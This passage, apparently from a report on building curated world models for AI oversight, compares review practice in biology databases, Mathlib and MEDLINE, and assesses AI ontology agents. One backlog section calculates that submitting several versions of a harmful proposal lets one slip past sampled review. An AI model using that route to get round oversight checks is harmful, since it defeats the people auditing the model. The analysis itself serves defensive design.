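PomBase asks authors for much more. They use its online tool, Canto, to enter complete annotations, with ontology terms and evidence, which a PomBase curator then reviews. Authors now accept 57 percent of these requests. Since 2012 they have supplied about a quarter of the 109,318 annotations that PomBase has gathered from small-scale experiments. In 2022 they contributed more than twice as many annotations as the staff did.

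The acceptance rate has risen steadily, but authors curated 137 papers in 2016, 110 in 2024 and 68 in 2025. Over the same years staff output fell by 260 papers, so authors have not made up for the lost curator time. They could also reduce the backlog only to a limited extent, because they mostly curate new papers and most of the backlog is old.

The evidence on quality is limited. *Canto*, a paper about the tool, points out that professional curators know many subjects broadly and can make errors that a specialist would avoid. *PomBase*, an earlier paper by the database's staff, describes the joint work of authors and curators as particularly accurate, but this is the staff's own assessment. Karp considered the quality of authors' annotations uncertain. He argues that an author who made a mistake in a paper will probably repeat it in the database, whereas a curator might catch it. Review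 by PomBase's staff reduces that risk, but it means every contribution still takes some curator time. Karp adds that authors' time costs money too, and that each author has to learn conventions that a professional curator learns once.

In AI oversight, the developers of an AI system correspond to these authors, because they know best what the system can do. They would probably respond to requests more reliably than biologists do, since they need the certificate, but they would also have a motive to leave out harmful effects. Curators would therefore have to check developers' axioms more thoroughly than PomBase checks authors' annotations, and would save less time.

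### Mathlib's review queue

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the Lean proof checker, has a well-documented review queue. Contributors submit pull requests, as ontology editors do, and software checks every proof. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) explain why people still review each pull request. A proof that compiles is correct, but there are usually several ways to set up a definition, and some make later work much harder than others. Reviewers judge these choices and teach newcomers how to make them.

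*The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that 11 maintainers looked after 140,000 lines of code. By 2025, about 30 maintainers were looking after 1.9 million lines. The average per maintainer rose from about 13,000 lines to about 63,000, although the two counts may treat comments and blank lines differently. About 1,500 pull requests were open, but some were waiting for their authors or for other pull requests rather than for a reviewer.

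The maintainers now do less of each review themselves. More than 50 small programs, called linters, check for bad style and common mistakes. A group of experienced contributors can approve a pull request before a maintainer makes the final decision, and about a third of the requests merged in the previous year had such an approval. A dashboard shows the total time each request has waited for review. GitHub shows only the date of the last update, which even a passing comment resets.

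Some of the maintainers' work adds no new mathematics. When Lean 4 replaced an incompatible earlier version, volunteers spent ten months converting about a million lines. They left more than 5,000 notes marking workarounds, and about 1,500 of these notes remained in 2025. Software now reports the number every week. Baanen and colleagues warn that this encourages people to fix the problems being counted and neglect others.

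AI has since made it much easier to write Lean code. The blogger thequantummilkman writes in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* that AI tools are contributing to a growing number of open pull requests. The blogger gives no statistics over time to support this, but says that maintainers report more spam.

In February 2026, a contributor to the Lean community's Zulip chat (2026) asked about code he had produced with an AI system. One definition had the name of a known result, the Fejér kernel identity, but its content was only "True" for every positive number. Lean would accept a proof of that statement because it is trivially true. Someone replied that the code needed a lot more work before Mathlib's "highly qualified and distinctly overworked reviewers" could consider it.

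Members of the Lean community have also discussed how to record AI's part in a contribution. In January, one member recommended on the community's Zulip chat that an AI system be listed as a co-author of each edit it helped with, as Mathlib had done for Harmonic's system Aristotle. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether code was still his if he had copied only parts of it from Claude. A world model that records provenance would need a rule for attributing such mixed work.

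Two of Mathlib's developers, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, have proposed a separate library for AI-generated mathematics, with no human review. Their proposal, which thequantummilkman quotes, is called "merely true". Software would merge anything that passes the automated tests and comes from an account with an identifiable owner. If a new version of Lean broke any files, the maintainers would delete them and leave AI agents to repair and restore them.

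This would protect the time of Mathlib's reviewers with little added risk of error, because Lean still checks every proof. A world model could have a similar annex for theorems that AI agents derive from its axioms. The axioms could not go there, because no software can check them against the world. The deletion rule would also be dangerous in a model for DNA screening, because a deleted file might be the one that lists a toxin.

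### A backlog in numbers

Suppose a world model receives 200 proposed axioms every working day and has ten reviewers. Each proposal takes 40 minutes to review, so each reviewer can handle 12 a day. Together they review 120, so the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 20,000 after 250 working days, or about a year. If the reviewers take proposals in order of arrival, one that arrives then will wait about 167 working days. These figures are invented, but 200 a day would be a modest number if AI agents were writing the proposals.

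Seventeen reviewers could handle 204 proposals a day, but that would shrink the backlog by only four a day, so clearing it would take 20 years. Twenty reviewers would clear it in two years. A project that hires late therefore has to pay for extra reviewers, and it also has to find and train them.

Triage could prevent the backlog without hiring. If a reviewer can tell in four minutes whether a proposal deserves a full review, sorting all 200 takes the team about 13 of its 80 hours a day. If half of them do, the remaining time is just enough to review those 100 in full, with no slack for a busy week or an illness. But triage will sometimes be wrong, and if it rejects one in twenty of the good proposals, the model loses 1,250 correct axioms a year, possibly including the missing toxin.

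Alternatively, the maintainers could accept every proposal and review a random 120 of each day's 200. If 5 percent of proposals are wrong and the reviewers catch every error in their sample, about 1,000 false axioms will still enter the model each year. The sample would give the maintainers a good estimate of how often proposals are wrong, which would help them judge how far to trust the model. But the model would no longer meet Dalrymple and colleagues' level 3, where experts audit all of it. Random sampling is also easy to exploit. A single harmful proposal has a 40 percent chance of escaping review. Someone who submits five versions of it has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one through unread, unless a reviewer who catches one looks for the others.

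The maintainers could also narrow the model's scope until only 120 proposals a day qualify. Biological databases already limit their scope. PomBase covers one yeast, and UniProt's curators say they lack the resources to actively curate species that only small research communities study. These limits leave biologists with missing information, but a subject missing from a world model could hide a harm. The verifier would therefore have to refuse a certificate to any system whose effects might extend beyond the model's scope. Companies would dislike that because fewer of their systems could pass. Narrowing the scope is still the best of these options for a small team, because every axiom behind a certificate would have had a full review. Triage could then reduce the work within that scope, and the maintainers could use sampling only for claims that no safety guarantee depends on.

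## How often errors occur and how far they spread

Maintainers who can't review every claim in a world model need to know how many of the unreviewed ones are wrong. Biologists have tried to estimate error rates in their own databases since the 1990s, and their estimates range from under 2 percent to nearly 90 percent, mostly because they differed in what they counted as an error and which entries they checked.

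A false claim can get into a database in at least four ways. A curator can misread a paper. A curator or a program can wrongly assume that a protein does the same job as a similar one. An editor can put a wrong relation in the ontology, like the one that made every protein involved in citrullination appear to make free citrulline. Finally, later experiments can overturn a finding that a curator recorded correctly, as happened with the enzyme SIRT5.

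No single test finds all of these errors. Rereading the cited paper reveals whether a curator misread it, but not whether the paper's finding was false. Testing an inference from similarity requires an experiment on the protein itself, or a substitute for one. The rate of wrong relations depends on whether one counts the links or the annotations they affect. Curators working with Term Matrix fixed 19 wrong links, which had affected over 45,000 annotations. The share of claims that science has overturned depends on how long one waits before checking.

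### Misread papers

*Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues, 2014) measured how often curators misreport what they read in two databases, EcoCyc, which covers *E. coli*, and a similar one for *Candida* yeasts. Software picked genes at random. Validators from outside each database then chose up to five facts from each gene's page and checked them against the papers cited there. They found 10 errors in 633 facts, or 1.6 percent. Because the samples were small, the true rate could be from 0.3 to 2.8 percent for EcoCyc and from 0.4 to 3.6 percent for the *Candida* database.

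Some of the mistakes were easy to make. One paper described an enzyme's activity in two parts of the cell but showed which part the protein Ynk1 came from only in a different section. The curator didn't connect the two passages and recorded the wrong location.

The validators made mistakes too. They first reported 21 errors, but in a few cases they had missed the fact in the paper. In four others the fact was correct, but the curator had cited the wrong paper or left one out. Keseler and colleagues didn't count these four, since they wouldn't mislead a biologist about the science. The maintainers of a world model probably should count them, because a claim with the wrong citation will stay in the model if someone later retracts the paper it really came from.

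The 1.6 percent covers only facts that the cited paper doesn't support. It leaves out facts that the curators failed to record, terms that were correct but too general, and findings that later papers overturned.

Users rarely report the errors that remain. EcoCyc gets about one report every two months. A database with 100,000 facts and EcoCyc's measured error rate of 1.4 percent would contain about 1,400 errors, and at six reports a year its users would need more than 200 years to report them all. Curators find more errors when they check one another's work. *Is systems pharmacology ready to impact upon therapy development?*, a study of drug data, recommends having two people curate each result independently and reviewing any disagreement, though this roughly doubles the labour.

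### Adding errors on purpose

*Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) describes a way to estimate errors in the March 2006 version of the Gene Ontology's sequence database without checking any annotation individually. It focuses mainly on annotations with the evidence code ISS, "inferred by sequence similarity", which a curator assigns when a protein resembles one that already has an annotation.

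Their method relies on similar proteins often having the same function, which means the proteins' annotations should often agree. They took 59,251 proteins with annotations based on other kinds of evidence. For each one, they searched for similar sequences among proteins that had only ISS annotations, and kept the match that agreed best. They defined a match's precision as the share of the ISS protein's terms that the other protein also had. The average precision was about 0.305.

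Precision falls short of 1 partly because similar proteins can have different functions and partly because some annotations are wrong. To separate the two causes, Jones and colleagues deliberately damaged the data. Their program copied the ISS annotations and replaced a random 2 percent of the terms with an error marker, then 4 percent, and so on up to 40 percent, with 100 copies at each level. Precision fell in nearly a straight line:

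precision = 0.305 − 0.282 × (added error rate)

They also had to estimate what precision would be if there were no errors at all. One estimate was the share of matches with at least one term in common, 0.442. It assumes that, without errors, these matches would agree completely and the others would still not agree at all. The second estimate was the average precision when UniProt's curators had annotated both proteins, 0.443, which assumes that UniProt's annotations contain no errors. Extending the line backwards until it reaches 0.442 gives the error rate already in the database:

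(0.442 − 0.305) / 0.282 ≈ 0.49, or 49 percent

The same procedure gave 13 to 18 percent for annotations based on other evidence and 28 to 30 percent for all the curated annotations.

These figures probably include a lot of disagreement that isn't error. Precision counts only exact matches, and Gene Ontology curators reading the same paper often choose different terms that are both correct. UniProt's curators share one set of guidelines, so their terms are likely to match more often than terms from different groups, even if the two sets are equally accurate. The method also treats a correct term as an error if nobody has yet recorded it for the other protein. Jones and colleagues report that their estimate rose when they required the proteins to be more alike, which also suggests that it depends on more than the number of errors.

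The straight line also seems to exaggerate the result. An added error lowers precision only if it replaces a term that matched. With precision at about 0.3, each percentage point of added error removed about 0.3 points of precision. In an error-free database, with precision at about 0.44, each would remove about 0.44 points. Jones and colleagues measured the slope in the existing database and extrapolated it back to an error-free one. With the steeper slope, the same gap gives 0.137 / 0.442, or about 31 percent, for the ISS annotations, and 11 to 14 percent for the others.

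On either calculation, the ISS annotations have more than twice the error rate of the others, so this comparison is more reliable than the 49 percent figure. A later study misquotes that figure as the possible error rate for "computationally annotated sequences", but curators had made or approved these annotations. The figure also applies to a database from 2006, before the Gene Ontology changed how it makes most of these inferences.

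### Enzymes with the wrong label

The earliest estimates came from comparing what different groups had written about the same genome. *ENZYMAP*, a paper on predicting changes to enzyme labels, cites error rates of 7 to 15 percent from one such comparison for a small bacterium. These are minimum rates, since a comparison can't detect a mistake that all the groups made.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, used a stricter test. They chose 37 families of enzymes that biologists had studied in detail and collected 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to those families. Each sequence had to fit the broad group of related enzymes, then fit the particular family, have the amino acids that the reaction needs, and score high enough against a statistical model of the family. A sequence that failed any step counted as wrong.

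In Swiss-Prot, which curators review, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the three databases that relied mainly on software, average rates for the broad groups ranged from 5 to 63 percent. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80 percent of the labels in at least one database were wrong. The test seems sound, because other researchers later did experiments on 27 of the proteins and the results agreed with it for 26.

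In GenBank NR, the largest of the databases, 85 percent of the errors were overpredictions, meaning that the label named one specific reaction when the evidence showed only that the protein belonged to a broad group. A similar mistake can happen when software reads a partial enzyme number, which biologists use to indicate that an enzyme carries out some reaction of a certain type. *ENZYMAP* reports that KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, had treated such numbers as specific and so assigned 58 of 135 *E. coli* genes to the wrong reactions.

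The families in this study were harder than average to label, because each has close relatives that carry out different reactions. Schnoes and colleagues therefore warn against applying their error rates to proteins in general. More worryingly, the share of mislabeled sequences in these families rose from almost zero among those submitted in 1993 to about 40 percent among those submitted in 2005.

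Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, ran laboratory tests on one class of oxidases in BRENDA, an enzyme database. They had 122 representative genes synthesised and put into bacteria, and 65 of the resulting proteins dissolved and could be tested. Of these, 24 had the domain (structural region) typical of the class, and 14 of the 24 worked as expected. Of the 41 without this domain, six acted on only one of the substances tested, which is unusual for the class, and the rest were inactive or showed no consistent pattern.

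In 2017, 78 percent of the proteins in the class lacked the typical domain, and Rembeza and Engqvist infer that at least that many had the wrong label. By 2019, 87 percent lacked the domain. Over those two and a half years, the class grew from 601 sequences to 1,659, while the number with the typical domain fell by 11. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* describes a machine-learning tool that produced similar figures. It left 86 percent of the 2017 sequences and 90 percent of the 2019 ones without the expected label.

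This class is probably much worse than most. The researchers became interested in mislabelling after a broader screen of oxidases, *Discovery of Two Novel Oxidases Using a High-Throughput Activity Screen*, in which 46 of 56 purified enzymes showed no activity, even with the substances they were supposed to act on. Some may have failed because they folded badly in the laboratory. Across BRENDA as a whole, Rembeza and Engqvist found that about 18 percent of sequences had little resemblance to any experimentally tested enzyme in their class. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) found 19 percent among 10.6 million bacterial proteins, using a more sensitive measure and a higher threshold. Low resemblance is a good reason to doubt a label, but it doesn't prove the label wrong.

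### The newest measurement, and why the rates differ

*Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, August 2026) reports figures for ten bacterial genomes. Software annotated the genomes, and curators then spent between a month and a year on each, correcting the entries from published experiments. They changed the names of 6,753 of 26,126 proteins. The researchers examined 1,907 of these changes and found that roughly half only tidied the wording. On average, about 13 percent of a genome's proteins (ranging from 5 to 23 percent) received a change that gave new information about what the protein does. The lowest figure was for a genome that another laboratory had already curated.

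Not all of those proteins had been labeled falsely. Some had been labeled "hypothetical protein", which is a gap, and others had a label that was correct but too general. But curators could correct the labels only of proteins that someone had studied, so errors in the others remained.

| Study | Entries checked | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keseler and colleagues | 633 facts that curators took from papers | The cited paper doesn't support the fact | 1.6% |
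| Jones and colleagues | Curated Gene Ontology annotations, 2006 | More disagreement between similar proteins than expected | 49% if based on similarity, 13–18% if not |
| Schnoes and colleagues | 37 difficult enzyme families, 2005 | The sequence doesn't fit the family | Near 0% for most families in Swiss-Prot, averages of 5–63% elsewhere |
| Rembeza and Engqvist | One enzyme class, 2017 and 2019 | The protein lacks the typical domain | At least 78%, then 87% |
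| Caspi and colleagues | Ten bacterial genomes annotated by software | A curator changed the stated function | About 13% of proteins |

The low error rates are for claims that a person took from a paper or reviewed, and the high ones are mostly for labels that software copied. The choice of proteins matters nearly as much, since a random sample of facts will have a lower error rate than a set of enzymes that are easy to confuse. An entry can also pass one test and fail another. If a curator had recorded the early account of SIRT5, the entry would have matched the paper but not later findings about the protein.

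A single error rate for a whole world model would therefore be of little use. Its maintainers would need separate rates for claims from experiments, inferred claims and relations between terms, each estimated from its own random sample. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one claim in a thousand is wrong, a validator would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors. Validators would also have to be very accurate, because about half of the errors reported in the test of EcoCyc and the *Candida* database were ultimately not counted.

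### How copying multiplies an error

The Gene Ontology has more than 800 inferred annotations for each manual one, according to Wood and colleagues' count from June 2025. If the 1.2 million manual annotations contained misreadings at the 1.6 percent rate that Keseler and colleagues found in two databases, there would be about 19,000 misreadings. If each supported the average number of inferred annotations, together they would support about 16 million. The real number could be much higher or lower, because some manual annotations support far more inferred ones than others.

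Errors multiply faster when people copy from copies. In 2002, Walter Gilks and colleagues published a probabilistic model of this process, which they called percolation. In their model, a database starts with some proteins that scientists have studied directly. Each new protein gets its label from a similar one already in the database, whose label may also be a copy. The new label can be wrong because the source was wrong or because the two proteins differ. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended the model to databases arranged in levels.

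A simple version shows how the errors add up. Let *e* be the share of original labels that are wrong and *c* the chance that copying a correct label makes it wrong. If wrong labels never become right by accident, the share that is wrong after *k* copying steps is

1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)ᵏ

If 2 percent of the original labels are wrong and each step has a 5 percent chance of adding an error, about 7 percent of labels are wrong after one step, 24 percent after five and 41 percent after ten. Shortening the chains would help far more than improving the curators, which would reduce errors only slightly. Even if every original label were correct, 23 percent would still be wrong after five steps.

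In a real database, the chains vary in length. If each new entry copies a random existing one and the database grows a thousandfold, roughly the ratio of inferred to manual annotations in the Gene Ontology, the average entry is about seven copies away from an experiment. With the same rates, about 31 percent of all entries would be wrong, compared with about 7 percent if each new entry copied only from the originals.

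Biologists can seldom trace a real chain of copied errors, because most databases don't record what an entry was copied from, but a shared spelling mistake can reveal copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes 99 protein entries that contain the word "Putaitve" instead of "Putative". Of these, 62 fall into eight families of similar sequences, so software had evidently copied the label from one related protein to the next. *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017) found that reuse of text is common within databases and detectable between them, and that some of this reuse follows patterns earlier work had linked to spreading errors.

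False claims about function spread in the same way. Schnoes and colleagues found a protein labelled as mandelate racemase, although its sequence clearly fits a different enzyme. Eleven very similar proteins carried the same wrong label. Caspi and colleagues cite a more widespread error, in which nearly every database listed a group of enzymes as releasing ammonia when they release urea.

Several kinds of error can combine. Rembeza and Engqvist think the errors in the enzyme class they studied may have begun with two *E. coli* enzymes that scientists had misidentified. One was placed directly in the class, and the other came in when a separate class was merged with it. Software then presumably gave the same label to similar proteins from other bacteria. The original curators may have read the papers correctly.

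### How long errors survive

Nobody seems to have measured how long a typical error lasts, but a few partial results suggest that many last for years. Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the 1,112 sequences they had found to be mislabeled in GenBank NR. Three had been corrected, one had lost its label, and the other 107 (96 percent) were unchanged. By 2022 some of the early "Putaitve" entries had been fixed, but Goudey and colleagues still found the misspelling in 83 records in GenBank and 46 in RefSeq, a more selective collection.

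One reason errors persist is that GenBank is an archive, so only the scientists who submitted a record can change its annotation, and they may have moved on to other work. Staff at RefSeq and UniProt can edit their databases' records, but a correction doesn't automatically reach other databases that have copied the old version.

Missing provenance is another reason. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured information about the source of the annotation in 73 percent. About a tenth of these, or 9 million records, cited a source that had since been removed or merged with another. Some of those sources were duplicates, so the records that cite them may be fine, but someone would have to check. For the 27 percent with no structured source, there is often nothing to check against. Even the Gene Ontology's evidence records had this weakness in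 2006. Jones and colleagues wanted to trace how errors passed from one ISS annotation to another, but the records identified the source protein only loosely and did not show which of its annotations the curator had relied on.

### Keeping chains short and withdrawing what depends on an error

The simplest protection is to forbid inference from inferred claims. Jones and colleagues report that the curators of UniProt's Gene Ontology annotations already did this. When they inferred a function from similarity, they avoided source annotations that themselves came from similarity or from software. In the example above, this rule would reduce the share of wrong labels from 24 percent to 7 percent. It depends on evidence codes, because without them curators can't tell which annotations came from experiments and which were copied.

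As a second rule, Schnoes and colleagues recommend claiming no more than the evidence supports. If a protein clearly belongs to a broad group but not to any one family, its label should name only the group. This would prevent most of the errors they found, but it would also make many labels vaguer. For DNA screening, a vague label such as "related to known toxins" would often be enough to send an order to a human reviewer.

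These rules limit new errors but don't correct existing ones. Correcting the source may be enough to fix an inference that software can recalculate. In *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications*, a statistical method assigned a bacterial protein to the wrong enzyme class with a stated probability of 1, because a very similar protein was mislabeled in the database. That probability didn't account for the chance that the label was wrong. The researchers read the paper behind the label, corrected the label and reran the method, which then gave the right answer.

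The Gene Ontology Consortium now does this kind of recalculation on a large scale. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, PAN-GO. Curators work with the family tree of a group of related genes instead of copying functions from one protein to another. They look at all the experiments on the genes in the tree and mark the branch on which each function probably first appeared. Every gene that descends from that branch inherits the function, unless a curator has marked its loss on a later branch. At least one descendant must have direct experimental evidence for the function, so an inference can't rest only on other inferences.

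The curators have built these models for 6,333 gene families, which cover about 82 percent of human protein-coding genes, with 68,667 annotations. For 62 percent of the annotations, the evidence comes only from related genes, often in mice or yeast. Each inferred annotation records the branch it came from and the experiments that support it.

This record lets the consortium withdraw claims automatically. About once a month, software compares the models with the latest release of the Gene Ontology. If curators have removed an experimental annotation and nothing else supports the function on that branch, the software removes the inferred annotations too. It also removes any that break a taxon constraint and updates terms that editors have retired. Additions are slower because a curator must consider what a new experiment implies for the whole family. Users also report mistakes. Over seven years,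 PomBase's staff made nearly 600 change requests and FlyBase's made over 200.

Feuermann and colleagues estimate that 90 to 97 percent of the new annotations are reliable. They checked what had happened to the October 2019 inferences by March 2022. New experiments had confirmed 2,354, and curators had removed 4,809, mostly because a more informative term had replaced them. In a random sample of 500 removals, 7 annotations had been wrong and another 20 were doubtful, which suggests that errors accounted for between 67 and 260 of all the removals. Dividing the number confirmed by the number confirmed plus the number erroneous gives 97 percent with the lower error figure and 90 percent with the higher.

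That estimate is probably too favourable. It leaves out the inferences that nobody had tested or removed, which were the majority. Gene Ontology curators also rarely record that a gene lacks a function. They did so in only 54 of the 11,102 new experimental annotations in the comparison, so a wrong inference had little chance of being contradicted. Feuermann and colleagues acknowledge that this causes them to underestimate the error rate. They also describe a common type of mistake, in which a gene's function changed after an ancient duplication but the model did not include the change. For example, the model assigned the human gene *CPT1C* an enzyme activity from its family, but the gene's protein carries out a different reaction in another part of the cell.

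Even so, PAN-GO links each inferred claim to everything it depends on, which most of the older databases don't do. A world model could store the same links for every claim that software or AI agents derive. When maintainers withdrew a source, the software would find the dependent claims, keep those with other support and withdraw the rest. It would have to repeat this for each withdrawn claim, since that claim may be the only support for others. Outside users with their own copies would need to receive the withdrawals too.

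When a study showing that a protein is toxic turns out to be flawed, a world model used for AI oversight should change the claim to "unknown" and treat the protein as dangerous until a curator has looked at it. If the software simply withdraws the claim, the screening system may start approving orders for the protein, although nobody has shown it to be safe. Automatic withdrawal is less risky in the Gene Ontology, where losing a correct inference by mistake leaves a biologist without some information for a while.

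## How suggestion tools were adopted, from rules to AI agents

The older suggestion tools that lasted in ontology work operate much like PAN-GO, where a person makes each judgement and a program repeats it. The newer AI tools make the judgement and a person checks it, so their value depends on how well people check.

### Rules and templates

InterPro2GO has supplied the Gene Ontology with annotations since the early 2000s. InterPro is a database that sorts proteins into families by characteristic patterns in their sequences. A curator links a family to a Gene Ontology term only if the term should hold for every member, and software then assigns the term to each protein that matches the pattern. Rules in UniProt's system, UniRule, can include more conditions, such as requiring that the protein come from a certain group of organisms or have a particular amino acid at a particular position.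 The rule for relatives of SIRT5 is one example.

With either system, a curator reviews one rule instead of thousands of annotations. A wrong rule can produce many wrong annotations, but once the curator corrects the rule, the software redoes them. Aleksander and colleagues cite both systems as examples of pipelines whose output experts review carefully, and report that the consortium has not changed its pipelines since its previous update.

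TermGenie did something similar for new terms. A curator chose a template such as "regulation of X" and filled in X. The program then wrote the name, definition and axioms, and used a reasoner to check that the term was new and place it in the hierarchy. It issued an identifier at once. Heiko Dietze and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2014 that TermGenie had produced 4,715 terms in four years, about half of the Gene Ontology's new terms in that period, and that editors had retired only 70 of the terms it produced.

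The templates left curators little room for error, but they also made it easy to add terms that few people needed. The consortium later retired *histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus* as too elaborate. That term follows the pattern "X involved in Y", which suits templates well. Few of the terms were retired early, which showed that they were well formed, but the question of whether the ontology should include them came up only years later.

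### Freebase and Wikidata's volunteers

In 2014, Google decided to close Freebase, its public database of general facts, and its engineers offered the contents to Wikidata. Wikidata's volunteers were wary of a bulk import, partly because many of the facts had no source. Google therefore built the Primary Sources tool, which showed each proposed statement on the page of the item it described, with buttons to approve or reject it.

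Thomas Pellissier Tanon and colleagues described the migration in 2016. They had prepared about 14 million statements, of which volunteers had approved or rejected roughly 90,000, or less than 1 percent.

A careful volunteer had to open a web page and look for the fact before making a decision, which then took one click. That work settled a single statement, whereas a curator who reads about a protein family for UniRule may settle thousands. The volunteers also hadn't asked for these facts, while a curator who opened TermGenie already needed the term, usually to record a finding from a paper.

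### MeSH indexing, from suggestions to automation

The US National Library of Medicine has gone furthest in handing work to software. It labels the articles in MEDLINE, its main database of biomedical papers, with terms from a vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, a 2025 case study of indexing errors, gives the example of a paper that mentions only "heart attacks" but gets the heading *myocardial infarction*, so a search for that heading will find it.

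For decades, people chose the headings. *MeSH indexing based on automatically generated summaries* (2013) describes a fairly small group of highly qualified indexers who read the full text of each article and chose from 26,581 main headings. Their workload was growing while their resources shrank, and the library expected that it would soon index more than a million articles a year.

The library began testing software in the 1990s. In 2002 it gave its indexers a program that suggested headings within the system they already used, and they kept the ones they agreed with, according to the review *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*. From 2011 the program did the initial indexing for a few journals on which it did well, and an indexer corrected the result.

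In December 2016 the National Library of Medicine started a project to assess how its indexing affected users. In July 2018 the library's *MEDLINE 2022* (2018) presented a five-year development plan. Its *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) then announced the move to automated indexing, because it would give users headings sooner and could keep up with the volume of papers. The library completed the change by mid-2022. That September, library staff reported that automation had effectively eliminated the backlog, after years in which articles had waited many months for their headings.

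The indexers now check the program's output, concentrating on genes and proteins, known ambiguities and clinical trials, and they also check random sets of articles, according to *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*. This pilot study notes that few public studies have compared the program with human indexers. It cites one that found the two about equally reliable at identifying diseases in texts such as patent claims, and another that found the program did poorly on terms that rarely appear in the literature.

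The pilot study ran 20 records from the year 2000 through the program and compared the results with the original human indexing. The program did better on articles from high-impact journals than on those from lower-impact ones. It tended to rank the label "Male" above "Female" and to leave out the labels for older patients. Twenty records are far too few to estimate an error rate, but such errors could bias a search for, say, drug trials in elderly women. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, a 2025 study, raises the larger concern that these omissions may compromise literature searches.

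Human indexing was also an imperfect standard. Mark Funk and Carolyn Reid found in 1983 that two indexers handling the same article agreed on only about 48 percent of the main headings. The library also had a reason to tolerate errors, because a searcher can still find an article with a missing heading by the words in its title or abstract. The maintainers of a safety model would not have that reason, because someone screening DNA orders has no other way to find a toxin that the model leaves out.

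The National Library of Medicine has kept changing the software, and its *MTIX* notice introduces a "next-generation" algorithm. Each new version needs to be compared with human judgement again, but the library now has far fewer articles indexed by people to use for the comparison.

### DRAGON-AI and plausible mistakes

Large language models made it possible to suggest whole ontology terms without a template. *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early test. The program takes a partial term, such as just the name *hydroxyprolinuria*, and looks up similar terms in the ontology. It gives these to a language model as examples in the prompt, and the model fills in the definition and the relations to other terms.

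They tested the program on ten ontologies, including the Gene Ontology and Mondo. They held back about 50 recent terms from each and tried to choose terms too new to have been in the models' training data. With GPT-4, about 89 percent of the parent terms the program proposed matched the existing ontology, but it found only half of the parents listed there, compared with about a third for a reasoner.

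Ontology editors then scored definitions for nine of the ontologies without knowing which definitions people had written. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant acceptable, the human definitions averaged 4.07 overall and the best model's averaged 3.63. Adding relevant GitHub discussions to the prompt improved the models' scores, but human definitions still scored higher.

The editors could also state how confident they were in each score. They clearly preferred the human definitions when their confidence was high, but rated the human and AI definitions about equally when it was lowest. Some editors said they felt the AI was "gaslighting" them, because a definition could read well and still be subtly wrong.

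Toro and colleagues measured only the reviewers' confidence in their own scores, though later papers, including those by Aleksander and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, describe the result as a difference between more and less expert reviewers. The less confident reviewers may have been less expert, but reviewers may also have been least sure about obscure terms, for which the human definitions could have been poorer. Either way, an AI-written definition should go to someone who knows the subject, and a reviewer who feels unsure should pass it on instead of approving it.

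The models in that test date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The finding about reviewers may well still hold. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are likely to be harder to spot, and a reviewer who has approved 50 good definitions in a row may read the next one less carefully.

### AI agents in the Cell Ontology

Editors began using AI agents for real changes within about two years. By April 2026, when Tan and colleagues described the workflow, the Cell Ontology's editors had merged 73 pull requests written by GitHub Copilot, a coding agent. An editor first decides whether a request is in scope. If it needs research, an AI search tool drafts a definition with references, and the editor checks each reference and removes unsupported claims. The agent edits the ontology file only after the details are settled. The pull request then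 goes through the usual automated tests and human review.

The agent in this workflow does more than Ontobot, which carries out commands written in a fixed language, but people still make the main decisions before it starts.

The editors also accept longer AI-written descriptions of cell types, which carry a note explaining what they are. By then they had accepted 434 of 607. A description is easier to get right than a definition because it doesn't have to hold for every subtype or species, and no reasoner uses it.

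To help with checking, the team built an agent called CLARA. It retrieves the papers cited for a term, splits the text into single assertions and reports whether the papers support or contradict each one. In a pilot with 689 assertions, its precision and recall were both above 0.9. The team plans to run it on every proposed edit before an editor sees it. Like the validators who checked EcoCyc's facts against the cited papers, CLARA can't detect when a paper itself is wrong.

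### One ticket, three curators and an agent

The fullest comparison of an agent with human ontology curators comes from the Experimental Factor Ontology, which covers diseases, traits and responses to drugs. Databases use it to label genetic studies, but it often lacks a specific enough term. McLaughlin and colleagues count 4,494 studies labelled only *blood metabolite level*, because the ontologies had no term for the particular metabolite.

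Their system divides the work among four agents. A coordinator plans the response to a request, an "ontologist" writes terms, a "curator" searches the literature, and an "importer" looks for existing terms in other ontologies. The agents look up identifiers in a live database because language models invent them. When the team asked GPT-5 for the features of a lung disease without this access, it gave the label "Excessive sputum production" to an identifier that belonged to a malformed artery near the collarbone.

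For the test, three expert curators and the agent system, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, each received the same ticket, which was to import 104 terms from other ontologies and add five new disease terms. The agent took between 42 and 61 minutes and the curators between 78 and 175. The curators' times included quality control, which someone would still have to do for the agent's work, but a curator can do something else while the agent runs. The agent therefore saves labour if a person can review its edits faster than they could make them. McLaughlin and colleagues don't report how long that review took.

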